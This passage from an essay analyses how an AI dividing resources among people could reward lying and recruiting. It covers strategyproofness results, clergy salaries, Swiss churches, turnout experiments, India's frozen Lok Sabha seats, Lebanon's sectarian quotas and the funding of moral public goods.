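People can even gain by converting themselves. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a simple version of CEV in *CEV-inspired models*. The AI would give each person's best possible result a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0, then choose the plan with the highest total. A commenter noticed that people could gain influence by no longer caring about differences near the ends of their scale. A Green who values every unit equally adds 0.01 to the total for each unit her cause receives.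 If she trained herself to care only about the range between 40 and 60 units, each unit in that range would add 0.05, five times as much. A lie detector would not catch her, because her new values would be real.

Rules that find good compromises also tend to reward lying. Armstrong proved this for two people in *In the Pareto world liars prosper*. He considered rules that treat both people alike and are efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one person without harming the other. The rules may choose an option outright or hold a lottery. The table gives each option's value to Xia and Yusuf in two situations.

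| Option | First situation (Xia, Yusuf) | Second situation (Xia, Yusuf) | What the rule hears after a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If both are honest, the rule must choose B in the first situation and E in the second. In the first situation, Yusuf could claim that B is worth only 0.4 to him, which produces the numbers in the last column. Given those numbers, an efficient rule will choose B, a lottery between A and B, or a lottery between B and C. Any chance of A would give Yusuf more than the 0.95 he gets by being honest. To avoid rewarding him for lying, the rule must choose B or a lottery between B and C.

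In the second situation, Xia could exaggerate how much she values B and D and produce the same numbers. The rule must then make the same choice, which gives her a true value of at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. So the rule rewards either Yusuf's lie or Xia's.

Flipping a coin to decide who chooses would keep both honest, but each would average only 0.5 in the first situation, where B would have given them 0.95. In *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem*, Armstrong concluded that variants of random dictatorship seemed to be the only strategyproof ways to bargain, and that they give up most of the gains from trade. Under other rules, a liar who knows an honest partner's values can get any result that the rule would produce for some set of values the liar could claim. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), he argued that liars can still profit when the default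 outcome comes from outside the bargain, as a guaranteed share would.

The Greens could exploit Nash bargaining by misrepresenting how they value additional resources. Suppose they care less about each additional forest, so that each Green values a fraction x of the common fund at √x, while the Blues value every unit equally. Maximizing the product x²⁰(1 − x)⁶⁰ then gives the Greens 25 units. If all the Greens pretended to value every unit equally, they would get 40.

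Similar limits apply to larger groups. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied voting rules that use chance to make voting strategyproof without a permanent dictator. He proved that when people rank three or more options, and the rule must never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, only random dictatorship is strategyproof. The draw need not give everyone an equal chance.

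In later work, people approved or disapproved of each option, and the rule divided money, time or probability among the options. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong showed in 2005 that, with at least five people and 17 options, no rule that treats all people and options alike can be efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing each of n people that at least 1/n of the outcome goes to options they approve of. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues published a stronger result in 2021, which they describe in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2023). With at least six people and four options, no efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee everyone any positive share. Their proof, which they found with a computer, works through 386 sets of preferences.

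They also give a short proof for rules that treat all people and projects alike. In it, five people must divide a budget among a park, a library, a school and a theatre. One likes only the park, one the park and the school, one the park and the theatre, and one the library and the school. The fifth, Eve, likes the park and the library.

1. If the library and the school changed places, the list of preferences would stay the same, so they must get equal amounts. These amounts cannot be zero, because the person who likes only those two must get something. Some money therefore goes to the school, which Eve does not like.
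2. Eve now pretends to like the library and the theatre. The school and the theatre have become interchangeable, so they must get equal amounts.
3. If those amounts were above zero, the rule could move the school's money to the park and the theatre's money to the library. By the stated preferences, this would help the person who likes only the park and harm nobody. An efficient rule must therefore give the school and the theatre nothing.
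4. The whole budget goes to the park and the library, exactly as Eve wanted, so her lie has paid.

This conflict arises even when only two people divide a varied resource, such as a strip of land. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) considers the point where each person thinks the strip splits into halves of equal value. If people might place that point in three or more different positions, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also ensure that neither person envies the other.

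Designers therefore have to choose which property to give up. The next table combines these results with the rewards from the toy society. The approval rule gives the whole budget to the option with the most approvals. The conditional rule lets each person direct an equal share of the budget, but only to the option they like that has the most support from others.

| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | Protects every person | Reward for converts |
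|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins | Yes | Yes | No | 100 units for 11 |
| Conditional rule | No | Yes | Yes | 1 unit each |
| Nash bargaining | Yes | No | Yes | 1 unit each |

Aziz and colleagues found that the conditional rule wastes little when few people take part. They also showed that the egalitarian rule becomes strategyproof if the organisers can exclude people from whatever they claim to dislike. A chess player who pretends that she cannot come on Tuesdays, hoping for more Thursday meetings, then has to miss the Tuesday ones. Exclusion deters people from faking dislikes, but a sincere convert would not mind being excluded from something she really dislikes.

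### Using values from before anyone knew the rule

If an AI used values that it could show people had held before they learned how it would divide resources, nobody could have changed those values in order to profit. A participant in Armstrong's 2011 discussion similarly proposed that the AI examine how people came to have their values and discount any change they had made to influence it. Armstrong's readers also asked how far back the AI would have to look, and whether children should benefit if their parents had altered their values before birth.

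Another suggestion was to work out what people would have said if they had expected random dictatorship, and then apply an efficient rule to those answers. This would remove the motive to lie but not the motive to recruit, because a convert is worth a unit on average under random dictatorship too. To remove both, the AI would have to imagine that people had expected a rule under which a group's size made no difference, such as faction shares, and then reconstruct how every movement would have grown. A church that had always sought converts for religious reasons would keep them, since it would have recruited them anyway.

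Using actual records would be simpler, but they would have to be old. Yudkowsky published CEV in 2004, and records from before then would leave out everyone now under 22. Factions would also argue over the date. If the toy society had 45 Greens in 2010 and 40 in 2020, choosing the earlier year would give the Green cause five more units, as much as five converts would.

Factions would also have to believe that the date would not change. If they thought there was a 30 percent chance that the designers would later replace it with a new one, a convert today would still be worth 0.3 units on average. That would discourage a campaign that used 0.5 units per convert, but not one that used 0.1.

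An AI could reduce last-minute campaigning without relying on very old records by averaging each person's values over ten years. Someone who converted a week before the end of that period would change their average by only about 0.2 percent. The rapid decline that Hackenburg and colleagues measured suggests averaging would filter out much of the effect of a single conversation. It would do little against a faith that kept its converts for the whole decade, and it would be slow to reflect sincere changes of mind.

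### Shares that nobody can give away

The other remedy is to make shares impossible to sell, lend or give away. This would prevent a missionary from gaining permanent control of someone's resources during a brief period of enthusiasm. Suppose an open share provides 0.01 units a year for 100 years, and a convert loses interest after one year. If she can give the whole share to the missionary's church on the first day, her conversion is worth 1 unit. If she can direct only each year's income, it is worth 0.01. If converting her takes 0.5 units, the missionary would seek her out only in the first case.

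The ban on gifts would also have to cover promises and irreversible projects. If a convert could spend 100 years of income on a cathedral at once, she could in effect give her share away. Limiting how much each holder could spend in a year would prevent this, but it would also delay large projects that people had good reasons to want.

The church would still gain from lasting conversions, since a convert who stayed for the full 100 years would direct the same 1 unit to it. Similarly, political parties already spend heavily to win votes, even though the law forbids people to sell them.

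The designers could go further and let people use their shares only for their own lives. A convert's share would then be worth nothing to a cause, but nobody could use a share to protect a forest, support a charity or help pay for something that everyone wanted.

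## What clergy pay, elections and frozen seats show about fixed shares

A reward for converts matters only if factions respond to it, and the evidence on whether they do has to come from human institutions. Governments have paid clergy fixed salaries, shared power in proportion to votes, and reserved seats in parliament for regions and religions. Each arrangement changed what someone could gain from a larger following, although the stakes were far smaller than a share of the reachable universe.

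### Fixed salaries for preachers

The philosopher David Hume wanted governments to pay the clergy so that they would recruit less. In his *History of England*, he accepted that most trades do best when their members depend on customers, because they then work harder and become more skilful, but he thought the clergy were an exception. A preacher who lives on his listeners' gifts has to draw them away from other preachers, and Hume expected him to do this by exploiting their credulity and teaching them to hate every other sect. In a passage that Beliefnet reprints, he advised rulers to "bribe their indolence" with salaries, so that clergy would only need to keep their flocks from straying.

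Szymkowiak (2017), in *Hume on Church Establishments, Secular Politics and History*, explains that Hume hoped a state church would dampen "enthusiasm", which then meant the fervour of people who believed God was inspiring them directly. Hume thought religion grew out of permanent human passions, so he did not expect it to fade away. He wanted to make it less dangerous by removing preachers' financial motive to stir up those passions.

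Adam Smith quoted Hume's argument at length in *Wealth of Nations* (1776) and agreed with part of it. He thought clergy who lived on gifts usually showed much more zeal than clergy with a guaranteed income. But he did not think a guaranteed income brought peace or made clergy more tolerant. Well-paid clergy tended to become learned gentlemen and lose their influence over ordinary people. When popular preachers attacked them, they could not compete, so they called on the government to persecute their rivals. His examples were the Catholic clergy, who turned to the state against the Protestants, and the Church of England, which turned to it against the dissenters.

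Smith preferred to leave religion alone and let sects multiply. He argued that zealous preachers were dangerous where a society had only one sect or was divided between two or three large ones. With hundreds or thousands of sects, none would be big enough to disturb the peace, and each preacher would learn moderation from having far more opponents than followers. This remedy would still reward preachers for winning converts. It relies on competition to keep every faction small, which may fail if one faction is much better at persuasion than the rest.

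Smith also described a case that fits neither man's theory well. The Presbyterian clergy of Scotland, Holland and parts of Switzerland had fixed incomes that were modest and fairly equal. Smith thought they had more influence over ordinary people than any other established clergy, because a minister with a small income could win respect only by behaving well. He wrote that these were the only countries where an established church had won over nearly everybody without persecution. If he was right, a secure income does not necessarily make a preacher idle, and the size of the income may matter as much as its security.

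### State support and recruiting in Switzerland

Neither Hume nor Smith had counts of what preachers did. Two centuries later, economists and sociologists of religion turned Smith's remarks into a general theory that state support makes favoured churches lazy and crowds out the others, and that removing this support revives religion. Stolz and Chaves (2018), in *Does disestablishment lead to religious vitality?*, tested this theory in Switzerland, where each of the 26 cantons has its own arrangements. All favour the Reformed and Catholic churches, some heavily and others barely at all. Berne, for example, pays the salaries of Reformed pastors, while Geneva only collects voluntary contributions from members.

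Researchers telephoned the leaders of about 1,000 congregations in 2008 and 2009 and asked what they did to attract people. Stolz and Chaves then compared the two favoured churches with other Christian congregations, many of them evangelical, and with non-Christian ones.

| | Reformed and Catholic | Other Christian | Non-Christian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to invite new people | 87% | 95% | 59% |
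| Encourages members to bring someone new | 68% | 93% | 50% |
| Contacts first-time visitors again | 65% | 77% | 31% |
| Grew over the previous ten years | 21% | 46% | 52% |
| Shrank over the previous ten years | 47% | 30% | 13% |

The first two columns match what Hume would have predicted. The favoured churches recruited less than other Christian congregations and were much richer, with a median yearly income of about 490,000 francs, compared with 180,000. The third column is harder to explain in terms of money. Non-Christian congregations had no state support and the lowest incomes, yet they recruited least. They also grew the most, probably because immigration brought them members they didn't have to recruit.

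Stolz and Chaves scored every canton's support for churches from 0 to 10 and did not find that churches recruited least where support was highest, which is the pattern we would expect if state support caused the difference. After they accounted for the type of congregation, a canton's score had almost no relation to how much a congregation recruited, how many people attended or whether it had grown.

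The history of two cantons is consistent with this. Geneva separated church and state in 1907, and Neuchâtel largely did so in 1943. Some Genevan Protestants had welcomed the change because they expected it to invigorate their church. The church became much poorer. It eventually put more effort into marketing, with little success, but did not turn to evangelism. Leaders occasionally proposed a stricter church that would seek converts, and each time the members voted to remain a "folk church" open to everyone. Stolz and Chaves conclude that most members would rather belong to a shrinking church than give up that idea of what a church is for.

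They also criticise the research that had supported the economic theory. The researchers assumed that people everywhere want religion equally, so any difference in churchgoing must come from what churches and governments do. These researchers also inferred how congregations behaved from surveys of individuals, without looking at any congregations.

Their own study is an imperfect test of Hume's proposal. The same two churches enjoy state support in every canton, so comparing churches cannot separate the effect of support from the effect of doctrine. Comparing cantons can, but the score combines very different kinds of support. Most cantons collect a church tax from members, who can stop paying only by leaving. Favoured churches with such a tax had, on average, more than four times the income of those without one. Revenue from this tax rises and falls with membership, so it resembles an open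 share more than a fixed salary. Berne's salaries are closer to what Hume had in mind, and a study limited to such payments might find a larger effect.

The Swiss evidence weakens the case for relying on fixed shares alone to restrain recruiting. An evangelical church seeks converts because it believes they will otherwise be lost. That may be a missionary's only motive, and giving each faction a fixed share of resources would not change it.

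### Turnout under majority rule and under shared power

Theology and history influence how hard a church works for new members, but a laboratory experiment can remove both. In *Turnout and Power Sharing*, Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) compared elections in which the majority takes all the power with elections in which each party gets power in proportion to its votes. They measured effort by turnout.

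In their model, each citizen supports party A or party B and has a personal cost of voting, such as the time it takes. She values full power for her party at 1 and no power at 0, and she votes if her expected gain is greater than her cost. Under majority rule, a single vote matters only when it creates a tie or breaks one, and either is worth half of full power:

expected gain = ½ × (chance of creating or breaking a tie)

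Under shared power, every vote matters a little. If a other people vote for her party and b people vote for the other, her vote raises her party's share of power by

(a + 1)/(a + b + 1) − a/(a + b)

Suppose two people have voted for A and six for B. Another vote for A would raise its share from 25 to 33 percent, while another for B would raise its share only from 75 to 78 percent. Supporters of the smaller party therefore have more reason to vote when power is shared. A larger fraction of them turn out, but Herrera and colleagues prove that this never fully makes up for their smaller numbers.

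Whether majority rule or shared power produces more effort overall depends on how close the contest is. Under majority rule, the chance that one vote decides the result falls slowly as the number of voters grows if a large electorate is evenly divided. If one side is clearly ahead, the chance falls exponentially and soon becomes negligible, so people on both sides stay at home. Under shared power, the gain from a vote shrinks at a moderate rate that doesn't depend on how opinion is divided. In a numerical example with about 3,000 citizens, turnout was higher under majority rule if the smaller party had more than about 45 percent support, and higher under shared power otherwise. In an electorate of that size, the toy society's 40 to 60 split would bring out more voters under shared power.

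The researchers then ran 1,900 small elections with students in California. Each election had nine students, split into two groups of 5–4, 6–3 or 7–2. Members of the winning group received 100 points each under majority rule, while under shared power the two groups divided the points in proportion to their votes. Voting cost each student a random bonus of up to 30 points in some elections and up to 55 in others. The instructions never mentioned voting or winning, so that students would think only about the points, each worth one cent.

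| Split | Cost of voting | Turnout under majority rule | Turnout under shared power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | Low | 63% | 51% |
| 6–3 | Low | 52% | 49% |
| 7–2 | Low | 39% | 46% |
| 5–4 | High | 46% | 37% |
| 6–3 | High | 41% | 36% |
| 7–2 | High | 29% | 36% |

Sharing power clearly reduced turnout in close contests, by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The increase in lopsided contests is less certain. It was about 7 points at both cost levels, with standard errors of 6.5 and 3.9 points, so chance could have produced it. The model predicted almost no difference for groups this small. The case that sharing power raises total turnout in lopsided contests therefore depends mainly on the mathematics of large electorates. The evidence is stronger that sharing power raises turnout among small parties. When voting was expensive and the split was 7–2, 52 percent of the smaller group voted under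 shared power, compared with 33 percent under majority rule.

This agrees with the earlier result that a very small sect gains more from recruiting under open shares than under majority rule. Replacing majority rule with open shares could lead two evenly matched factions to recruit less, while leading many small ones that had given up recruiting to start again.

Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2016), in *Turnout Across Democracies*, found that turnout first rises and then falls as a system moves away from proportional power. Giving the largest faction a bonus, to keep some of the decisiveness of majority rule, might therefore lead to more campaigning than either fully proportional power or full majority rule would.

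Evidence from national elections is mixed on whether proportional systems raise turnout. Political scientists have often said they do, but Switzerland has a proportional system and low turnout, and turnout in New Zealand fell after the country adopted one. The model predicts mixed results because some countries have close elections and others don't. Countries also differ in culture, in the number of parties and in their reasons for choosing an electoral system, which is why Herrera and colleagues turned to laboratory experiments.

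The experiment did not test persuasion, because the computer assigned each student to a group and nobody could change sides. It shows how rules affect the effort people make for a cause they already support, but they may affect efforts to win over opponents differently. It also did not test a truly fixed share. If each group had received the same points regardless of how many members voted, nobody would have had a reason to give up the bonus, and the model predicts that turnout would have fallen to zero.

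### India's frozen seats

India has tried something closer to a faction share. Its constitution gives each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to population, and originally required seats to be reallocated after every census. Under that rule, a state with a lower birth rate gradually loses seats to the others. Hubinger raised a similar problem with dividing the future equally among people, which would reward factions for creating new members.

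In 1976, India's parliament froze each state's number of seats on the basis of the 1971 census. According to Surya and Sriram (2026) in *Issues for Consideration*, a PRS Legislative Research briefing, the freeze was due to last until the first census after 2000, but in 2001 parliament extended it until the first census after 2026. The government called the extension a "motivational measure" that would let states pursue lower population growth without losing seats.

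The states' populations then grew at different rates. According to Onmanorama's *Why 50% delimitation formula is unconstitutional* (2026), each member of parliament from Kerala, in the south, represented 1.07 million people in 1971, and each member from Uttar Pradesh, in the north, 1.05 million. By 2011 the numbers were 1.67 million and 2.5 million, so a vote in Kerala carried about one and a half times as much weight as one in Uttar Pradesh. The widest gap that year was between Kerala and Rajasthan, which had 2.76 million people per member according to Jha's *New delimitation strengthens one balance while weakening other* (2026).

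Surya and Sriram calculated how seats would shift if a house of about the same size were reapportioned using the 2011 census. Tamil Nadu would fall from 39 seats to 32 and Kerala from 20 to 15, while Uttar Pradesh would rise from 80 to 89 and Bihar from 40 to 46. These changes had built up over forty years, and the southern states would have to accept them all at once. If a fixed share lasts longer, its holders lose more when it ends, so they fight harder to keep it.

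In April 2026, when the freeze was about to run out, the government proposed a bill that would have raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850 and again divided seats by population. Ministers promised that every state would get 50 percent more seats, but the bill did not include that promise. Surya and Sriram estimate that Kerala would have had 30 seats under the promise and only about 22 under the bill's text. The bill failed because the vote of 298 to 230 in its favor was well short of the two-thirds majority that a constitutional amendment needs.

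The government returned in December with a package that would write the 50 percent increase into law, keep each state's share of seats on the 1971 basis until 2051, and reserve a third of the seats for women. The Lok Sabha approved the constitutional amendment by 363 to 166, and the upper house by 177 to 65, according to Outlook India's *Delimitation Bill Passes Rajya Sabha 177-65*. One southern party, the DMK, agreed to support it after receiving a written guarantee that Tamil Nadu would keep its 7.18 percent of the seats, as Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* reported. The amendment is not yet law. At least 14 state legislatures must ratify it before the president can give assent, according to Nair (2026) in *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026*.

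Giving every state more seats will not make votes more equal. In *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance*, published in the Hindustan Times, Milan Vaishnav and Andy Robaina of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimate that a vote in Kerala will count 1.9 times as much as a vote in Bihar in 2029, and 2.4 times as much in 2051. By 2051, Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan would together have 82 fewer seats than their populations justify. The 2051 figures are uncertain because birth rates are now falling in the north too.

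Vaishnav and Robaina give two possible reasons why the northern states did not resist. The party governing the country also governs most of them, and the scholar Pranay Kotasthane suggests that southern leaders care more about keeping their seats than northern leaders do about gaining some. If people generally feel losses more strongly than missed gains, a fixed share will tend to outlast the reasons for it. India adopted this fixed share for about 25 years, and it will have lasted 75 if the states ratify the amendment.

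It is unclear whether the freeze reduced births. Birth rates fell both in states that gained from it and in states that lost, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Indian Express' *India's fiscal federalism must be reimagined* argues that birth rates depend on long-run economic development and that the family-planning programmes of the 1960s and 1970s had little to do with them. On its account, the real motive for the freeze was money. The central government controlled most state finances, and a state's power in parliament affected how much it received, so the freeze favoured richer states where birth rates had fallen early.

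There is better evidence that politicians notice the reward when it seems about to return. In March 2025, with the freeze due to expire, M. K. Stalin, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, urged newly married couples to have children soon because the state might otherwise lose seats. Few couples probably followed his advice, but his appeal illustrates that a fixed share discourages growth only while people expect it to stay fixed, as noted earlier about recording dates.

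Joining a state's electorate in India is also easier than joining most factions with fixed shares. Anyone who moves from Bihar to Kerala and registers there gets a more powerful vote. But because Kerala gets no extra seats, each newcomer slightly dilutes the votes of everyone already there, as a new Green would dilute the shares of existing Greens under a fixed faction share.

### Lebanon's sectarian quotas

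India's fixed shares go to states, whose people may hold any belief, while Lebanon's go to religions. Lebanon's last official census, in 1932, found that Christians made up about half of the residents. The political scientist Rania Maktabi showed in 1999 how much the balance depended on who counted as Lebanese. The authorities included many emigrants, most of them Christian, which made the Christian majority larger, and they left out some people who lived in the country.

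At independence in 1943, Lebanon's Christian and Muslim leaders agreed in the unwritten National Pact that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. By custom, the speaker of parliament came to be a Shia Muslim. Parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims, so a house of 99 had 54 Christians and 45 Muslims. By the 1970s most observers believed Muslims had become the majority, but the ratio stayed the same. No government has held another census, partly because any result would reopen the argument over shares.

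Scholars disagree about whether the quotas reduced conflict or worsened it. Arend Lijphart, who developed the theory of power-sharing between communities, judged in 1977 that Lebanon's system had worked satisfactorily for about thirty years, apart from a short civil conflict in 1958. He thought its main weakness was that the fixed ratio and reserved offices favoured Christians and could not adjust as their share of the population declined. Critics of power-sharing argue that the quotas made religion the basis of all political competition and so helped to cause the civil war of 1975 to 1990, which killed more than 100,000 people. The quotas alone cannot explain the war, since armed Palestinian groups also operated from Lebanon, and Syria and Israel both intervened.

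The Taif Agreement of 1989, which Lebanese members of parliament negotiated in Saudi Arabia, changed the ratio to one Christian seat for every Muslim seat and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. The Muslim share of seats rose from 45 to 50 percent, although by most estimates Muslims were already well over half the population. Parliament grew to 108 seats and then to 128, of which 34 now go to Maronites, 27 each to Sunnis and Shias, and smaller numbers to other communities. Lebanon changed its ratio after more than a decade of war, whereas India's parliament has revised its own arrangements by vote, with much bargaining.

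Fixed shares did not stop people from fighting for control within a community. In the last years of the war, the Shia movements Amal and Hezbollah fought each other, and so did two Maronite forces, the Lebanese Forces militia and the army units under Michel Aoun. These conflicts had other causes, including the rivalry between Syria and Iran. But they fit the expectation that if a faction's share is secure, people will compete for the right to direct it.

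Outsiders could also influence who filled a community's seats. Under the rules of the 1990s and 2000s, everyone in a district voted for all of its seats, whatever their religion. Mostly Muslim voters could therefore choose who filled a seat reserved for a Christian, and Christian politicians complained that this happened with many of the seats. In 2013, some of them supported a bill to have each community elect only its own members, but it never became law. The toy society's Greens had the same problem when 41 Blues signed up to vote on how to spend the Green units.

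Cross-voting can also have benefits. In a 2014 book on welfare in Lebanon, the political scientist Melani Cammett studied whom sectarian parties help with health care, schooling and food. Parties were more likely to serve people outside their own community when they were seeking power through the state and faced no serious rival within that community. Parties with such a rival concentrated on their own community. A party that needs votes from members of other religions has a reason to treat them well, and a strict faction share would remove that reason.

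The Taif Agreement described the end of political sectarianism as a national goal and called for a plan to achieve it in stages, but the quotas remain more than three decades later. The politicians who would have had to abolish them held office because of them. Bassel Salloukh and colleagues argued in 2015 that postwar leaders kept the system going by handing out public jobs and services through sectarian networks, which made people depend on the leaders of their own community. The same leaders weakened trade unions and other groups that might have united people across religious lines.

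The arrangement is hardest on people who don't want to belong to any of the groups that hold shares. Lebanon recognises 18 religious communities, whose own laws govern marriage, divorce and much of family life. It has no general civil marriage, so couples who want one often travel to Cyprus. Since 2009, citizens have been able to remove their religion from the civil register, but every seat in parliament is reserved for a community, so people who belong to none have no seat to stand for. Timofey Agarin, Allison McCulloch and Cera Murtagh call the general problem "exclusion amid inclusion", meaning that an agreement that brings the main rival groups into government can shut out everyone who belongs to none of them.

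Lijphart later preferred systems that don't specify the groups in advance. Under proportional elections, voters can form any party they like, religious or not, and each party receives seats in proportion to its votes. A secular Lebanese voter would then count as much as a Maronite or a Shia. But a party's share would again grow with each convert.

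## What separate shares fail to fund and fail to prevent

Salaries, reserved seats and quotas each give their holders control of a portion of something. An AI that divided the universe this way would let every owner ignore what the others wanted. That freedom is the main attraction of separate shares, but it also means that projects everybody wants a little may go unfunded, and that a few owners may do things almost everybody else abhors.

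### Goods that everyone wants and nobody pays for

A moral public good is an outcome that many people value a little for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Relieving poverty in distant countries is one example, and ending factory farming may be another. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why separate owners might neglect such goods even if each owned a galaxy.

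In the essay's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. If they all choose simulations, each gets only one galaxy they value. If they all build civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much to them, so the outcome is a thousand times better by everyone's standards.

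To find when such a deal is worthwhile, let x be what one person spends on private projects and y what everybody together spends on the public good. Let m be the value to each person of a unit of public spending, compared with a unit spent on their own projects. Then each person's utility is

u = x + m·y

Suppose N people have one unit each. If they all keep it, then x = 1 and y = 0, so everyone gets 1. If they all give it, then x = 0 and y = N, so everyone gets mN. Giving is at least as good for everyone when mN ≥ 1, which means

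N ≥ 1/m

When m is a thousandth, 500 people who pooled everything would each get back 0.5 for every unit they put in, and would regret it. A thousand people would break even, and a million would each get back 1,000 per unit.

But no single owner has a reason to give. An owner who moves her unit from private to public spending gives up 1 and gets back m, so she loses 1 − m whatever the others do. If the other 999,999 have given, she gets 1,000 by giving and 1,000.999 by keeping her galaxy. If nobody else has given, she gets 0.001 by giving and 1 by keeping. Every owner reasons the same way, so they all keep their galaxies and end up with 1 each.

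Forethought also works through a case in which people need ordinary comforts, which matter less as people get more of them. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each values private projects 5 billion times as much as the public good.

| Who decides | Comforts | Private projects | Public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
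| 10 billion equal owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When the owners act together, each dollar one of them gives up adds $10 billion to the public good, because everyone else gives a dollar too. They even cut back on comforts to pay for more of it.

Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping some means of joint funding, such as a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. It warns against futures in which individuals have total control of their own resources, or in which millions of independent states can't make one another contribute. Yampolskiy's personal universes come close to such a future. If a treaty between two powers gives each leader control of half of everything, N is 2, and the leaders will pool their resources only for a goal that both value at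 least half as much as their own projects.

All this assumes that private projects can absorb any amount of resources. Suppose instead that 100 people share 1,000 units equally, and each wants 1 unit for a good private life and has no private use for more. Each will give the remaining 9 units to the public good without any agreement, for a total of 900. These people therefore lose nothing by holding separate shares. A benevolent-enough dictator with the same tastes would give the public good slightly more, 999 units, because he would spend only 1 on himself.

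People might also keep behaving roughly as they do today. Donors who learn that a charity does enormous good per dollar very rarely move money to it from their private spending, so Forethought considers a model in which everyone spends a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goals, whatever the price. In that model, acting together would not raise the fraction. Across the models Forethought tried, joint funding never reduced spending on public goods, but spreading power widely sometimes did. Forethought still thinks unlimited private wants are reasonably likely to matter most.

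### Why voluntary agreements might fail

The owners could try to solve the problem with a contract in which each promises to contribute only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone to sign, each owner has good reason to do so, but a single stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires fewer people, each owner hopes that enough others will sign for the contract to take effect without them.

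Forethought calculated how much this hope lowers a contract's chance of success. In one example, 1,000 people each value a dollar of public spending at one cent, and a contract takes $1 from every signatory if at least 900 sign. Success would give each person $9 of value for $1. When everyone is equally likely to sign and nobody can gain by changing their mind, each person is about 89.5 percent likely to sign, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value public spending a hundred-thousandth as much as private spending, success would be worth $900 to each person, but its probability falls to 0.001 percent.

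People sometimes pay for public goods without coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out. Praise and disapproval can persuade neighbours to look after a park. Forethought expects such pressure to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which may be too small to fund goods that need millions of contributors to be worthwhile. Contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might do better, but Forethought has examined them less closely.

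A very capable AI could make a unanimous contract less fragile by predicting exactly who would accept it. But those predictions would also give people a reason to change their own values. Someone who stopped caring about poverty would no longer benefit from the contract, so the AI would leave her out and the others would fund what she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to contribute. The reward for winning converts, by contrast, gives people a reason to spread their values rather than abandon them.

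The AI could respond by offering the contract to everyone who had ever cared about the good, and cancelling it if any of them refused. Like a sealed share, this offer would depend on people's past values. It would also require a trustworthy record of those values, and the AI would have to commit before people's values changed. Forethought worries that this would become a race to commit first. It concludes that taxation, despite its faults, is the best method so far.

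It also discusses a more speculative method, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it may contain vast numbers of people who reason as we do, and one person's choice to fund a shared good is evidence that many of them will choose the same. If her decision made it 1 percent more likely that each of a million such people would give a unit, she could expect 10,000 extra units. If she valued each of those at a thousandth of a unit of private spending, together they would be worth 10 units to her, and she would have given up 1. She could not free-ride, because keeping her own unit would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs. But this argument will persuade only people who accept that evidence about distant strangers is a reason to act, and who care what happens in places they can never affect.

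### A common fund brings back the reward for converts

Taxation solves free-riding by creating a common fund, which somebody has to control. If a tax in the toy society puts F of the 100 units into the fund, each person keeps an open share of 1 − F/100 units. The majority decides how to spend the fund, and it could pay for something both sides value or give everything to its own cause.

Suppose again that each convert costs the Greens 3 units, so that recruiting does not pay with open shares alone. With a fund, the 11 converts who give the Greens a majority bring the whole fund as well as their own shares:

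F + 11 × (1 − F/100) = 11 + 0.89F

Winning those 11 converts takes 33 units. If the fund holds 20 units, the Greens gain 28.8, for a net loss of 4.2. If it holds 30, they gain 37.7, for a net gain of 4.7. They break even when 11 + 0.89F = 33, which makes F about 25. A society that wanted to tax itself for the common good without starting a contest for converts would therefore have to keep the fund below about a quarter of its resources.

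That limit depends on how evenly the society is divided.

| Greens at the start | Converts needed for a majority | Fund above which recruiting them pays |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2 | 4 units |
| 45 | 6 | 13 units |
| 40 | 11 | 25 units |
| 30 | 21 | 53 units |
| 20 | 31 | 90 units |

When opinion is almost evenly split, even a very small fund is worth campaigning for. The limit also falls when persuasion takes fewer resources. If each convert took 2 units to win over, the 40 Greens would start campaigning once the fund passed about 12 units. Sealed shares raise the limit because late converts no longer bring their shares with them, so the Greens would gain only the fund by winning over 11 people. If each convert took 3 units, the limit for the 40 Greens would be 33 units.

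The society could require a larger majority, such as 80 people, to spend the fund, and return the money to everyone if no plan reached that number. The 40 Greens would then need 40 converts at a cost of 120 units, which is more than the society owns. But this rule makes converts valuable in other cases. Suppose there are 20 Greens and 80 Blues, with 30 units in the fund. The Blues have exactly enough votes to pass their plan, which leaves the 20 Greens with 0.7 units each, or 14 in total. If the Greens convert one Blue, the plan fails, everyone gets their tax back, and the 21 Greens have 21 units. The Greens' total rises by 7 units, while the conversion costs 3.

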